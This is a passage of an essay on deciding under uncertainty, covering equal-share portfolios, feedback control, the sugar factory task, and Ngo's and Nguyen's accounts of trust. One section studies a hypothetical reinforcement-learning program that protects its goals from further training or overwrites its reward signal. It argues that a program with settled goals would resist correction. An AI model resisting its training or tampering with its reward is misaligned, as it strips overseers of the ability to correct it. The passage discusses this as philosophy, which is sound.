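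The farmer faces the same trade-off when she estimates how often the operator releases water. She could use the share of past seasons with a release. This estimate is unbiased, and if the true rate is *p* and she has *n* independent seasons on record, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. She could instead ignore the records and always guess one half, which has zero variance.

| Seasons on record | True rate 0.4: always say 0.5 | True rate 0.4: use the records | True rate 0.1: always say 0.5 | True rate 0.1: use the records |
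|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.160 | 0.018 |
| 24 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.160 | 0.001 |

If the true rate is 0.4, she does better by ignoring her records until she has 24 seasons of them, but if it is 0.1, she should use them from the start. Simple rules therefore do better when data are scarce and the rule happens to suit the surroundings. Studying which rules suit which surroundings is a central part of Gigerenzer and Brighton's programme.

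A Bayesian can rightly reply that throwing the data away is never best for someone with the right prior. If she reasons as if she had seen ten wet seasons and ten dry ones before her five real ones, her average squared error is about 0.008 at a true rate of 0.4, which is lower than for either method in the table. But with the same prior, her error rises to about 0.10 at a true rate of 0.1, and she can hardly tell from five seasons of records which case she is in. The Bayesian and the person who ignores the data both rely on a prior belief that the rate is near a half.

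### Equal shares

The best-known test of a simple rule against elaborate ones comes from finance. In the 1950s, Harry Markowitz worked out how an investor who cares only about the mean and variance of her returns should divide her money. To use his method, she has to estimate the expected return of every asset and how the returns vary together. For 25 assets, she needs 25 averages and 325 variances and covariances. The simple rule is to put an equal share, 1/N, into each of the N assets, which requires no estimates. Markowitz himself said he had split his retirement savings evenly between shares and bonds to avoid feeling stupid whichever way the market went.

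DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal division with 14 models of optimal investment on seven sets of monthly returns. The models included Markowitz's own and many later ones meant to reduce the harm from bad estimates, including Bayesian methods, bans on short selling (betting that an asset will fall) and a maxmin rule for investors with several priors. At each month, the researchers estimated what a model needed from the previous 120 months, formed its portfolio, recorded the next month's return, and moved forward a month. Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. They reported these monthly ratios in *1/N* (2006), a draft of the article:

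| Assets | Equal shares | Markowitz, with hindsight | Markowitz, in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock-market sectors | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| US industries | 0.14 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Country indexes | 0.13 | 0.21 | −0.07 |
| Three broad US portfolios | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Twenty US portfolios and the market | 0.16 | 0.51 | −0.07 |
| The same twenty and four factors | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

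(The seventh set gave almost the same results as the fifth.) With hindsight, Markowitz's method would have done far better than equal shares. In practice, errors in the estimates wiped out the whole gain, and the method did worse than equal shares on every set, though only slightly on the one with three assets. Some other models beat equal shares on particular sets. For example, a portfolio that minimised variance without short selling reached 0.36 on the last set. But no model was consistently better than equal shares.

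An example from the same draft shows how a small error in an estimate can badly distort a portfolio. Two assets each have a true expected return of 8 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.99. Since they are practically the same asset, the right division is half and half. If the investor overestimates the first return by one percentage point, Markowitz's formula puts 635 per cent of her money into the first and −535 per cent into the second. With real data, the weight on the world share index swung between about −80,000 and +256,000 per cent.

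DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the optimiser would need. In the simplest case, where the investor knows the variances and covariances and has to estimate only the expected returns, Markowitz's method beats equal shares on average once the number of months M satisfies

M > N / (S*² − S₁²)

Here S* is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and S₁ is the Sharpe ratio of the equal-shares portfolio. With US stock market values of 0.15 for S* and 0.12 for S₁, the formula gives about 3,100 months for 25 assets and 6,200 for 50. The published figures, which also allow for errors in the covariances, are around 3,000 and 6,000 months. Gigerenzer has popularised the 6,000-month figure as 500 years.

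The formula's result also depends heavily on the gap between the two Sharpe ratios. If the best portfolio has a ratio of 0.40 and equal shares 0.20, about what the sector data gave, 25 assets need only a little over 200 months. After following the later debate, Collins decided in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* to stop repeating the five-hundred-year figure, although he still thinks equal shares can be a sound rule.

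Much of that debate concerns the ten-year window. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blamed the result on short rolling samples, which often imply expectations that no investor would hold. For example, in February 2009, US share prices over the previous sixty months showed an average loss of 5.66 per cent, while bonds had earned about 3 per cent. An investor who used these figures as a forecast would have no reason to own shares. When Kritzman and his colleagues used longer samples, or merely plausible guesses, optimised portfolios usually did better than equally weighted ones. They restated this position in 2025. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that even a modest ability to forecast returns makes optimising worthwhile.

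*Bounds on Portfolio Quality* (2014) supports the diagnosis. On 86 years of returns from eleven US portfolios, equal shares had a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.65, and Markowitz's method, applied with hindsight, had 0.99. But if 0.99 is the best anyone could achieve, a method using five years of data has an expected ratio of at most 0.57. A record that short doesn't contain enough information to beat equal shares, whatever method an investor uses.

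Two later tests came closer to the original result. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. More strategies beat equal shares than before, which Gelmini and Uberti attribute to more volatile markets, but none did so on every set of data and every measure. Using all the earlier returns instead of a fixed window didn't change this. Li tested 13 optimising rules that other researchers had claimed were better than equal shares, and none beat equal shares consistently across thousands of sampled sets of assets. Li used sampled sets because a rule may look good on the few its inventor chose.

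*Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou, 2024) offers the most satisfying explanation of why equal shares do well. If a single common factor drives all returns, and the remaining risks cancel out across many assets, then equal shares approach the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows. Stock markets roughly fit this description. When there are few assets relative to the months of data, an investor can do better by combining equal shares with an estimated portfolio.

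Equal division also involves an easily missed judgment about what to count as one of the N options, since the rule doesn't define them. Collins points out that someone with two bond funds and three share funds could put a fifth into each and hold 60 per cent in shares, or divide the money equally between the two kinds of asset and hold 50 per cent. DeMiguel and colleagues divided money equally among assets whose selection already drew on a good deal of knowledge about markets.

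### Correcting an error without knowing its cause

A simple rule fixed in advance has no way of dealing with a surprise. Feedback does, because it changes the action whenever the result is off target. Suppose the farmer wants 10 centimetres of water in an irrigation ditch. If nothing interfered, setting her sluice at 10 would give a depth of 10. But there is a leak she doesn't know about, which takes away 4. Each morning she measures the depth and opens the sluice further by half of whatever is missing:

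next setting = present setting + *k* · (target − depth), with *k* = 0.5

| Morning | Setting | Depth | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 13.94 | 9.94 | 0.06 |

The setting approaches 14, which exactly makes up for the leak. She never measured the leak and may not know there is one. She would do the same thing if the water were evaporating or a neighbour were taking it.

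The method works because the setting equals 10 plus half the sum of all past shortfalls, so the extra opening remains when the shortfall disappears. Engineers call this integral control. If she instead set the sluice each morning at 10 plus half the current shortfall, the extra opening would shrink as the shortfall shrank, and the depth would settle at about 7.3. A controller that responds only to the current error can sustain a correction only while some error remains.

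She still needs to know which way the sluice works and roughly how strong it is. Each correction multiplies the shortfall by 1 − *gk*, where *g* is the effect of one unit of sluice on the depth, so the shortfall dies away if *gk* is between 0 and 2. With *k* at 0.5, the sluice could be almost four times as strong as she thinks, and the ditch would still settle at 10. But if she has the direction wrong, so that turning the handle "up" closes the sluice, *g* is negative and every correction increases the shortfall. Her corrections also never fully catch up with a disturbance that keeps growing. If the leak widens by 1 every day, she ends up with a permanent shortfall of 2.

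With feedback, she therefore needs to know roughly how the sluice affects the water level, but not what is disturbing it. This is often an advantage, because many things might lower the water and there is only one sluice.

### Having enough responses

The sluice also has to open far enough. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), stated a general limit of this kind in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He called it the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of different states something can be in.

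Suppose the river can raise the ditch by any whole number of centimetres from 0 to 5, and the farmer has a drain with three settings, which lower the water by 0, 2 or 4. By choosing the setting after she sees the river, she can keep the final depth to 0 or 1. She can't keep it to a single value, because six disturbances and three responses leave at least 6/3 = 2 outcomes. In general, if no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome, then

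number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

To hold the depth exactly, she would need as many settings as the river has levels. She would also need to tell the levels apart to choose the right setting.

An agent much smaller than its world will always face more disturbances than it has responses, but the law's condition fails when one response gives the same outcome for several disturbances. Planting the high field, for example, gives 6 whether or not the operator releases water. An agent can also block disturbances instead of responding to them, and Ashby gave a tortoise's shell as an example. Finally, the agent needs to control only the few quantities it cares about. The farmer can ignore most differences between seasons on the river because they don't affect her crop.

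### Controlling what one perceives

In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), the American engineer William Powers argued that people and animals act by feedback, varying their movements as needed to keep some perception close to a reference value, rather than planning movements and then carrying them out. A driver in a gusty crosswind, for example, turns the wheel as far as needed to hold the car's apparent position in its lane, without deciding in advance how far that will be. In Powers's perceptual control theory, feedback loops form a hierarchy, with higher loops setting the reference values of lower ones.

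In his standard experiment, a person uses a handle to keep a cursor on a mark while a computer pushes the cursor about with a smooth random disturbance. The person sees only the cursor, whose position is the sum of the handle's effect and the disturbance. People soon do this well, and the handle's movements become almost a mirror image of the unseen disturbance, with a correlation close to −1. The correlation between the cursor and the handle is usually low, so the visible stimulus explains little of the response.

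Richard Marken, who worked in the same tradition, gave people the same disturbance twice without telling them. They moved the handle in nearly identical ways both times, even though the small cursor movements that remained on the screen were different. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each sight triggers a particular movement. A simulated controller that moves the handle at a speed proportional to the error closely reproduces a person's handle movements.

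These results show that a person can cancel an unseen disturbance well with a mechanism much like the farmer's sluice rule. They don't show that this is the only mechanism people use, because the disturbances were random and left little to predict. When a target moves in a regular pattern, people learn to follow it with less delay than their reaction time would allow, which an error-driven rule alone can't explain. Powers also claims that all behaviour works this way, but these results cover only keeping a cursor on a mark.

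His approach includes a test for finding out what another agent is controlling. An observer guesses which quantity it is, disturbs that quantity, and checks whether it changes less than it would if nothing were controlling it. If the reservoir stays at almost the same level through wet and dry months, the operator is probably holding it steady, and the farmer could learn this without knowing the operator's reasons.

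### The sugar factory

Tracking is mostly a matter of hand and eye. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied something closer to a management problem. People ran a simulated sugar factory by choosing the size of its workforce each month, from 100 to 1,200, and tried to reach and hold a target output, typically 9,000 tons. They weren't told the rule that produced the output. If W is the workforce in hundreds and P the output in thousands of tons, it was

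next P = 2W − present P + a random −1, 0 or +1

An output within 1,000 tons of the target counted as a success. Across three experiments, practice made people significantly better at controlling such systems, but no better at answering written questions about them. Explaining the system to people improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to think aloud as they worked.

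The game is harder than it looks because high output in one month lowers output the next. Suppose the factory has 600 workers and makes 6,000 tons. Leaving out the random part, a manager who hires 100 workers for every thousand tons of shortfall goes up to 900 and gets 12,000 tons. He then goes back to 600, and output falls to the minimum. Smaller corrections of the same kind also lead to growing swings, only more slowly, so the accumulating rule that fixed the ditch makes the factory's output less stable. If he keeps 900 workers, output alternates between 12,000 and 6,000 tons.

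The rule that works is to set the workforce halfway between the target and the present output, which means employing more people after a month of high output than after a month of low output. Because workers come in hundreds and the output is partly random, even this rule succeeds only about 25 times in 30. People who got good at the game had learned something that fit this unusual factory, whether or not they could state it.

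For some years, psychologists took the study as evidence for two separate kinds of learning, one conscious and one not, especially because people who controlled the factory better sometimes answered the questions worse. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge*, proposed a simpler explanation. Someone who quickly reaches 9,000 tons and stays there sees only a few of the factory's possible states, while a poor manager sees many more and so can answer more questions about what would happen in each. Their two experiments supported this explanation but also showed limits to the effect.

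Dienes and Berry (1997) still held, in a review, that people can learn to bring a system to a chosen level without being able to describe freely how they decide. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) discusses how hard it is to tell whether someone's knowledge is explicit, since the answer depends on the criterion. A manager might remember that 800 workers was a good choice when output stood at 7,000 tons, and remember a dozen similar cases, without ever seeing the rule that connects them. Those memories would explain both good control and poor answers. But they are still information about how the factory behaves, so the sugar factory task is good evidence that people can control a system they can't explain, but weak evidence that they can do so without any model.

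### Waiting for the gauge

The farmer's original problem leaves little room for feedback, since she plants once and harvests once. But suppose a river gauge shows, in the first weeks of the season, whether the operator is going to release water. She could wait for the reading and then plant whichever field suits the season. Planting late reduces her harvest by 1, so she gets 9 from the low field in a dry season and 5 from the high field in a wet one.

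| | No release | Release | Expected value | At *p* = 0.2 | At *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low field | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10*p* | 8 | 4 |
| High field | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait | 9 | 5 | 9 − 4*p* | 8.2 | 6.6 |

Waiting has the highest expected value for every *p* between one sixth and three quarters, so a farmer whose evidence allows anything from 0.2 to 0.6 doesn't need a more precise estimate. Waiting is also the best choice under the maxmin rule, because its lowest expected value over that range is 6.6, and under the regret rule, because it never leaves her more than 1 short of the best choice. Only Wald's older rule, which looks at the single worst result, favours the high field, because her worst season there brings 6, compared with 5 after waiting. A family that would go hungry on 5 has good reason to use Wald's rule.

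(An engineer would call this feedforward, not feedback, because the gauge measures the disturbance before it has done any harm. Like feedback, it lets her act on what the operator does without knowing why he does it.)

The advantage of waiting depends on how well the gauge reading predicts whether water will come later in the season. Let *p* now be the chance that the gauge shows a release, and let *q* be the chance that water still comes later after a dry reading. That water would destroy the crop after she had already taken the loss from the delay. The low field is then worth 9 − 10*q* after a dry reading. With *p* at 0.4, waiting beats the high field only if *q* is below about 0.23. She no longer needs to predict the operator's actions without evidence, but she does have to believe that what he does in spring is a guide to what he will do in summer.

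### When corrections fail

Feedback over several seasons depends on a similar belief. One rule is to plant the low field after a dry season and the high field after a wet one. Suppose half of all seasons are wet, and let *s* be the chance that a season is like the one before it. The rule earns 3 + 5*s* on average, while always planting the high field earns 6.

| Chance that a season repeats the last | Average yield of the rule |
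|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 |

Correcting an error helps only to the extent that the error is likely to happen again. If the operator's habits persist, she does well without knowing what they are. If he tosses a coin, she is reacting to noise and would do better to stay uphill. If he tends to alternate, she is almost always in the wrong field.

The same dependence limits simple rules that involve no feedback. Collins still has some faith in equal shares because they are robust in an unstable world. This is partly right, since a rule that uses no estimates can't have outdated ones, but the rule itself can become outdated. Always guessing one half is an excellent rule while the operator's rate is 0.4, but a poor one if a new operator brings the rate down to 0.1. The farmer couldn't learn of this change from the rule.

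Delayed feedback causes errors even when nothing else changes. In the ditch, a farmer who corrects the whole shortfall each morning, with *k* at 1, gets the depth right on the second day. If her measurements reach her a day late, the same rule gives depths of 6, 6, 10, 14, 14 and 10, and the cycle repeats indefinitely, because she keeps opening the sluice for a shortage she has already corrected. Smaller corrections would let the depth settle, but it would stay wrong for longer, and someone who doesn't know how long the delay is can't tell how small the corrections should be.

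Ashby pointed out that a regulator that acts only on errors can never be perfect, because some error must occur before it can respond. An error of a few centimetres in a ditch does no lasting harm, but a farmer ruined by her first flood cannot correct anything.

Finally, feedback controls the measured value, which may not be what matters. If the farmer's measuring stick reads 2 centimetres too high, her rule will bring the reading to 10 but hold the water at 8. The stick would not detect salt building up in the soil. If the river gauge belongs to the operator, waiting for its reading works only as far as he is willing to keep it accurate.

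## Decide how far to trust it

A farmer who waits for a reading from the operator's gauge is making her plans depend on him, whether or not she thinks of it that way. Ngo proposes that, for each part of the world an agent can't model or control, it choose how deeply to entangle its beliefs and actions with what happens there, according to how much it trusts that part. He calls this a relational stance, or a second-person perspective, because it is more like dealing with a neighbour than like studying an object or sorting through sensations. It is his alternative to treating everything unmodelled as an enemy, which he thinks has too many drawbacks. An agent can still distrust a part of the world completely, but it doesn't have to begin by doing so.

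### The operator's notes

Suppose the operator starts sending the farmer a note each spring saying whether he will release water. She puts the chance of a release at 0.4, so without the notes either field is worth 6 on average. If she follows the notes, she plants the low field when he says he won't release water and the high field when he says he will.

| | Dry season (60%) | Wet season (40%) | Average |
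|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the notes and plant high | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Follow them, and every note is true | 10 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Follow them, and every note is false | 6 | 0 | 3.6 |

If *h* is her credence that the notes are true, following them is worth 3.6 + 4.8*h*, which is more than 6 when *h* is above one half. (A sender she knew to be always wrong would be as useful as an honest one, because she could do the opposite of what his notes suggest and still average 8.4.)

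An honest sender can still mislead. Ngo points out that people can be honest with each other only if they share a code, and nothing in nature fixes which sign stands for what. Shaking one's head means "no" in some countries and "yes" in others. He compares a language to a Schelling point, a choice that people converge on because each expects the others to expect it. If the operator hangs out a red flag to mean that the river is safe, and the farmer reads it as a warning, she averages 3.6 even though he is honest. A reader who knows his code gains 2.4 a season from the same flag, while one who has it backwards loses 2.4. Ngo therefore doubts that anyone will find a measure of trust-weighted information to match the one Claude Shannon found for information in general. He thinks trust belongs to a particular sender and receiver and can't be separated from them.

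A Bayesian may well ask what the word "trust" adds to this, since *h* alone determined the result. *Trust develops gradually via making bids and setting boundaries*, which gives Ngo's earlier definition, raises the same question. It describes trust as letting another agent act as it wishes, without trying to control it, because you believe it will take your interests into account, and that belief can have a credence like any other.

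His answer in 2026 is that an agent can't always update on what a source tells it, because its hypotheses are incomplete and it can't represent what the source believes. This doesn't explain the notes well. The two columns of the farmer's table are already "water" and "no water", and she can judge how often the operator is right without knowing any of his reasons, just as a beginner can take a grandmaster's advice about a chess move.

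But suppose she gets a note from the operator saying that he has already emptied the reservoir for repairs, and that the spring which waters her high field will dry up. Her table has no column for this, so she has no credence to update with Bayes' rule. She has to add the column and give it a weight. If she has no time to inspect the spring, she can base that weight on little except her opinion of the operator, rather than on what she knows about dams. She can then treat her trust in the note as an ordinary probability. If the note is true, the low field is worth 10 and the high field nothing. If it is a trick to lure her down to the river before a release, the low field is worth nothing and the high field 6. She should plant low if her credence in the note is above three eighths. Ngo's reason is strongest in cases like this one, where a source supplies a possibility as well as evidence about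 it.

### Sources that know more than the learner

Most of Ngo's examples concern an agent that depends on something much better informed than itself. The simplest is the cell, which should be more open inside a friendly body than outside one. The cell has no hypotheses about bodies, and natural selection has set how much its boundary lets through. The example therefore shows that the right degree of openness depends on the surroundings, but not how an agent could work it out for itself.

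Ngo argues that a young child can't hope to determine which of its parents' many claims are correct, and that its main task is to judge how trustworthy they are in general. That one judgment is much easier for a child than thousands of separate ones. The child can then weigh its parents' advice and corrections against other evidence, such as what it sees. Ngo also suggests that parents are a reasonable guide to how trustworthy the rest of the world is, and that this may be why people who struggle to control their emotions so often had traumatic dealings with their parents. He offers this explanation as a hypothesis and gives no evidence for it.

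Ngo extends the argument to instincts. Many of our gut feelings reflect what helped our ancestors survive and get along with other people, even though we can't work out the reasons by introspection. Ngo accepts that evolution's "goals" sometimes differ from ours and that some instincts don't suit modern life, but thinks most people reach these conclusions too easily. However, natural selection favours reproduction, which often, but not always, goes with a good life. To know when to trust an instinct, we therefore need at least a small model of what it was good for.

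Ngo's hardest case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a training process gives a program numerical rewards for what it does and adjusts it to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. He expects a capable program to end up with goals that almost certainly differ from those the reward signal represents. The better it reasons, the more reason it has to protect its goals from further adjustment. He asks when it could be rational for such a program to leave the reward signal unchanged even though it can overwrite it.

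In the easy case, a program already knows how it wants to change and can see that the reward will push it that way. In the hard case, it thinks a particular reward will push it the wrong way. Ngo says it should still hesitate to interfere, to the degree that it trusts the source of the reward to know things it doesn't and to have its best interests at heart. The program can't simply learn what the source knows from the reward, because a single number carries very little information and the program's hypotheses can't represent the rest.

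The answer depends on the learner having interests beyond its present goals. A child who wants only sweets has no reason to let a parent train it out of wanting them. It has a reason if it also wants to grow up well and suspects that it doesn't yet know what that involves. A program that regards its goals as unfinished could reason in the same way. But a program whose goals are settled could trust its trainers' knowledge completely and still resist, because it would expect them to use that knowledge to replace its goals. Trust of this kind can therefore keep a learner open to correction only if the learner still regards its goals as unfinished.

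### Letters from a devil and an angel

A number carries little information, and Ngo uses a thought experiment to examine richer messages. In it, you receive a letter from a superintelligent devil who is extremely malevolent towards you, and the letter is the only way he can ever affect your world. Ngo thinks you should burn it, or at least not read it.

This conflicts with the standard result that a Bayesian never gives up anything to avoid free information, but that result assumes that reading only informs the reader. In that case, she could read the letter, take account of the fact that a devil chose to write it, and carry on. If the letter can also alter her judgment or her wishes, she may not ignore it as she had planned.

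If the letter comes from an equally intelligent angel who wishes you well, Ngo thinks you should do more than just read it. He suggests reading it somewhere quiet, rereading it, meditating on it and perhaps even taking psychedelics while reading, so that it affects your instincts, habits and values as well as your picture of the world. He notes that Christians, who believe the Bible comes from such a source, treat it in much the same way.

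The two letters suggest that the mind has layers, with boundaries that control what passes inwards. The outer layers stop information from sources the person distrusts and let information from trusted sources travel further in. Ngo uses the term "Knightian updating" for the spread of information a person already has to deeper parts of her mind. He claims that failing to do this holds most people back, most of the time, much more than failing to update their beliefs does, and that practices of emotional healing roughly try to fix it.

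He also thinks that Knightian updating is hard to reverse, unlike Bayesian updating. Suppose the farmer gives even odds to two theories about the operator, and a neighbour's story multiplies the odds in favour of one by nine. If she learns that the neighbour invented the story, she can divide by nine and return to even odds, provided the story hadn't ruled out either theory. After reading the devil's letter, she has no such number to divide by, so she would have to undo the letter's effect using the judgment that the letter had changed.

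One commenter objected that reading the devil's letter doesn't fit the definition, since nobody already knows what is in an unopened letter. It seems best to treat this as two steps. The reader first takes in the words, which is ordinary learning, and the danger is that the words then spread inwards without the reader's consent. Someone who could reliably stop them at the outer layer would lose nothing by reading. The advice to burn the letter therefore rests both on distrust of the devil and on a plausible claim about how minds work, which is that people's inner boundaries leak, at least against a superintelligent writer.

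Another commenter saw no need for a new framework here. Someone maximizing expected utility would already burn the letter if reading it would lead to a worse outcome on average, and game theorists have long known that more information can leave a player worse off. The commenter is right about the decision itself, because a person can expect reading the devil's letter to go badly without imagining what he would write. It is harder to calculate how badly, or to decide how much to let a letter from someone between an angel and a devil influence her, because she would have to foresee the effects of ideas she has never had.

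### Beliefs that others make true

Ngo wants trust to govern intentions as well as beliefs, so he treats an action as a kind of belief. In another essay from 2026, he describes a mind as a web of beliefs in which neighbouring beliefs mostly agree, though the web as a whole may be inconsistent. Some beliefs come true because something outside the web responds to them. When you believe that you are about to raise your arm, your nervous system raises it. Ngo defines an action as a belief that you expect an external "actuator" to watch and try to make true.

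An actuator can be a limb, but it can also be one's future self or other people. Someone who forms an intention for next week trusts her future self to carry it out. A candidate who sincerely expects to win an election may gain supporters because they can see that she expects it. On this account, what an agent can do depends partly on which actuators it can rely on, so raising an arm and asking a friend for help differ only in degree.

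Ngo uses a race to explain the role of wants. Suppose your chance of winning is 0.36 if you train this month and 0.04 if you don't, and you think there is a 0.25 chance that you will train. Your credence in winning is then 0.12. Active inference, a theory of the brain on which Ngo draws, represents a goal as a belief held artificially high. If you set your credence in winning at 0.28, you can make your beliefs consistent by raising the chance that you will train to 0.75. But someone who wants to win should simply train, and if you set your credence in winning above 0.36, your beliefs would be inconsistent however likely you were to train. Ngo suggests a gentle upward pull on the belief in winning instead of a fixed value. Evidence fixes the 0.36 and the 0.04, so the only other belief that can change is the one about training, which can rise to 1.

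The idea that an agent acts by choosing beliefs comes from fixed-point decision theory, which Demski set out in *FixDT* (2023), crediting several colleagues. An agent starts with a function *f* that gives, for each credence *p* it might adopt, the probability the event would then have. It has to settle on a credence that doesn't refute itself, so that

*f*(*p*) = *p*

A credence that satisfies this equation is a fixed point. If there are several, the agent picks the one with the highest expected utility. Demski requires *f* to be continuous, which guarantees at least one fixed point.

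Suppose the farmer's neighbours can sense how confident she is that they will help with the harvest, and are more likely to come if she expects them. For example, if she believes they will come with probability *p*, the actual probability might be *f*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

| Her credence that they will come | Chance that they come |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 |
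| 0.9 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 |

She would be right if she were certain that the neighbours will come, certain that they won't, or thought it an even chance. Since each belief would be correct if she held it, she can't use more evidence about them to decide which to hold. *FixDT* would have her choose 1, certainty that they will come. Her trust helps to determine how reliable they are, and this is the clearest way in which trust could be more than an estimate of somebody's reliability.

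This may be hard for her to learn. If she starts with a credence of 0.4 and adjusts it towards what she observes, she sees help a little less often than she expected and lowers her credence. She then sees help even less often, and her credence slides towards 0. If she starts at 0.6, it climbs towards 1. The fixed points at 0 and 1 are attracting, and the one at 0.5 is repelling. Demski argues informally that an agent can learn attracting points but probably not repelling ones, and notes that the attracting ones may be terrible and the repelling ones wonderful.

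She may never reach even an attracting point. Suppose she also has a second theory, that the neighbours never come whatever she expects. As long as she expects nobody, both theories predict an empty field, so however many harvests pass, she won't learn that she could have had help. One reviewer of Demski's essay was more hopeful, and sketched how an agent that chooses only among attracting points could learn which of two systems it controls and which is a fair coin.

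All this depends on other people responding to what the farmer believes. If the neighbours respond only to an invitation, then inviting them is an ordinary act with some chance of success, and the textbook method can handle it. A dam operator miles away can't tell how confident she is. Beliefs that work like actions are more likely to matter among people who know each other well, or between a person and her future self.

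She can, however, choose how much the operator knows about her plans. Ngo notes that agents can make themselves easier or harder to predict, for instance by taking the obvious option or by choosing at random. Suppose the operator could hold the water back all season, and she is considering telling him that she will plant by the river. A friendly operator would hold it back and she would get 10, while a hostile one would flood her crop and leave her with 0. Keeping quiet is worth 6, so she should tell him only if her credence in his goodwill is above 0.6. To follow his notes, she needed a credence of only 0.5 in his truthfulness. The two decisions require different levels of trust because they expose her to different losses.

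### Trust as not asking

Philosophers have mostly held that one can trust only an agent, because trust involves thinking that the other has goodwill, will respond to one's needs or has made a commitment. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes another form of trust, which is relying on something without thinking about whether it is reliable. Someone who trusts in this way is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will do its job and to dismiss questions about whether it will. A strong enough reason can overcome these dispositions, but it has to be stronger than a reason that would merely lower one's confidence.

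People can trust the ground in this way. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but doesn't trust it, so she tests each foothold before putting her weight on it. On a pavement, she trusts the ground and thinks about something else. Nguyen collects accounts by people who felt betrayed by the ground after an earthquake, though they still had to rely on it. He thinks they felt this way because trusting something makes it part of one's own functioning, so its failure feels like the failure of one's memory or hands. He adds that farmers who rely on the weather are disappointed when it fails them but don't seem to feel betrayed, probably because nobody tries to make the weather part of themselves.

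Nguyen's best evidence that this isn't simply a credence comes from a car accident in which another driver lost control and hit him head-on. Afterwards, he would have given the same estimate of how considerate and responsive the average driver is, and he relied on other drivers as much as before, but he couldn't stop worrying about them. This is one man's recollection, and his deeper expectations may have changed without his stated ones. Still, climbers report the opposite change. A beginner may know that modern ropes don't break in normal use and still be unable to stop thinking about the rope. In one training method, she falls a short distance repeatedly until she is bored, and then falls from a little higher. She learns almost nothing new about ropes, but her fear comes to match what she already knew. This is as good an example of Knightian updating as any that Ngo gives.

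A decision theorist can explain some of the value of not asking. Suppose the farmer could find out whether a note was true by walking to the dam for a day, which would lower her return by 1. If she makes the walk every spring, she averages 7.4. If she acts on the notes without checking, she averages 3.6 + 4.8*h*, which is more once *h* passes about 0.79. When *h* is between 0.5 and 0.79, she does best to use the notes but check them. So even a Bayesian should stop checking once the notes are reliable enough. Someone who trusts in Nguyen's sense also resists reopening the question. That frees her attention, but if a new operator takes over, she will probably notice later than a farmer who still makes the walk.

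Nguyen and Ngo agree that trusting something means letting it influence us without checking it, but for different reasons. Nguyen's agent has too little attention to keep checking everything it could. Ngo's agent lacks the concepts it would need to check, however much time it had. They also disagree about whether trust is a relationship. Nguyen says one can trust somebody who doesn't know one exists, such as a walker ahead on dangerous ground whose footsteps one follows. Ngo calls his view second-personal, but his example of evolution fits Nguyen's account better, because evolution doesn't address anyone. Nguyen's account also better fits his own example of a toddler who eats whatever his father hands him. The toddler has never asked whether his father is trustworthy, whereas Ngo's child estimates how trustworthy its parents are.

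Nguyen is also more explicit about the risks of trust. He and his wife keep a shopping list on their phones, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it without wondering who added each item. The list works because they don't question it, but that also means anyone able to edit it could decide what they buy. In his view, the efficiency can't be separated from the vulnerability. Trust also extends further than the person who gives it can see. A patient who relies on a doctor also relies on the researchers the doctor has read, and on the statisticians and instrument makers behind them. A farmer who trusts the operator's notes also trusts the operator's instruments and whoever gives the operator orders. This makes it harder for her to do what Ngo recommends and keep her uncertainty about one region from spreading to the rest of her beliefs.

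### Knowing who sent the letter

The thought experiment about the letters tells the reader who wrote them. In practice, as one commenter pointed out, this may be the biggest unknown. A person who can't judge how intelligent the sender is doesn't know how much to defer to him, and one who can't judge his aims doesn't know whether to let him influence her at all. The commenter suggested asking first what a letter could do:

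| | Little possible benefit | Great possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Little possible harm** | No strong reason to avoid it | Read it |
| **Great possible harm** | Burn it | Depends on trust in the sender |

Only one of the four cases requires a judgment about the sender. This advice is useful for weak channels. The farmer can safely read a note that says "water" or "no water", since she could lose at most one crop. The advice is less useful when the writer is superintelligent, because the reader can't model how much such a writer could do with a page of text.

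A letter signed by an angel may have been written by a devil, who would sign it the same way. If a clever enemy could have written the same words, nothing in the letter can establish who wrote it, and an enemy would want the reader to study it closely to find out. Reasons to trust the letter must therefore come from something the sender doesn't control. Ngo partly recognises this when he prefers gut feelings to religious doctrines as a guide because gut feelings are harder for an adversary to tamper with.

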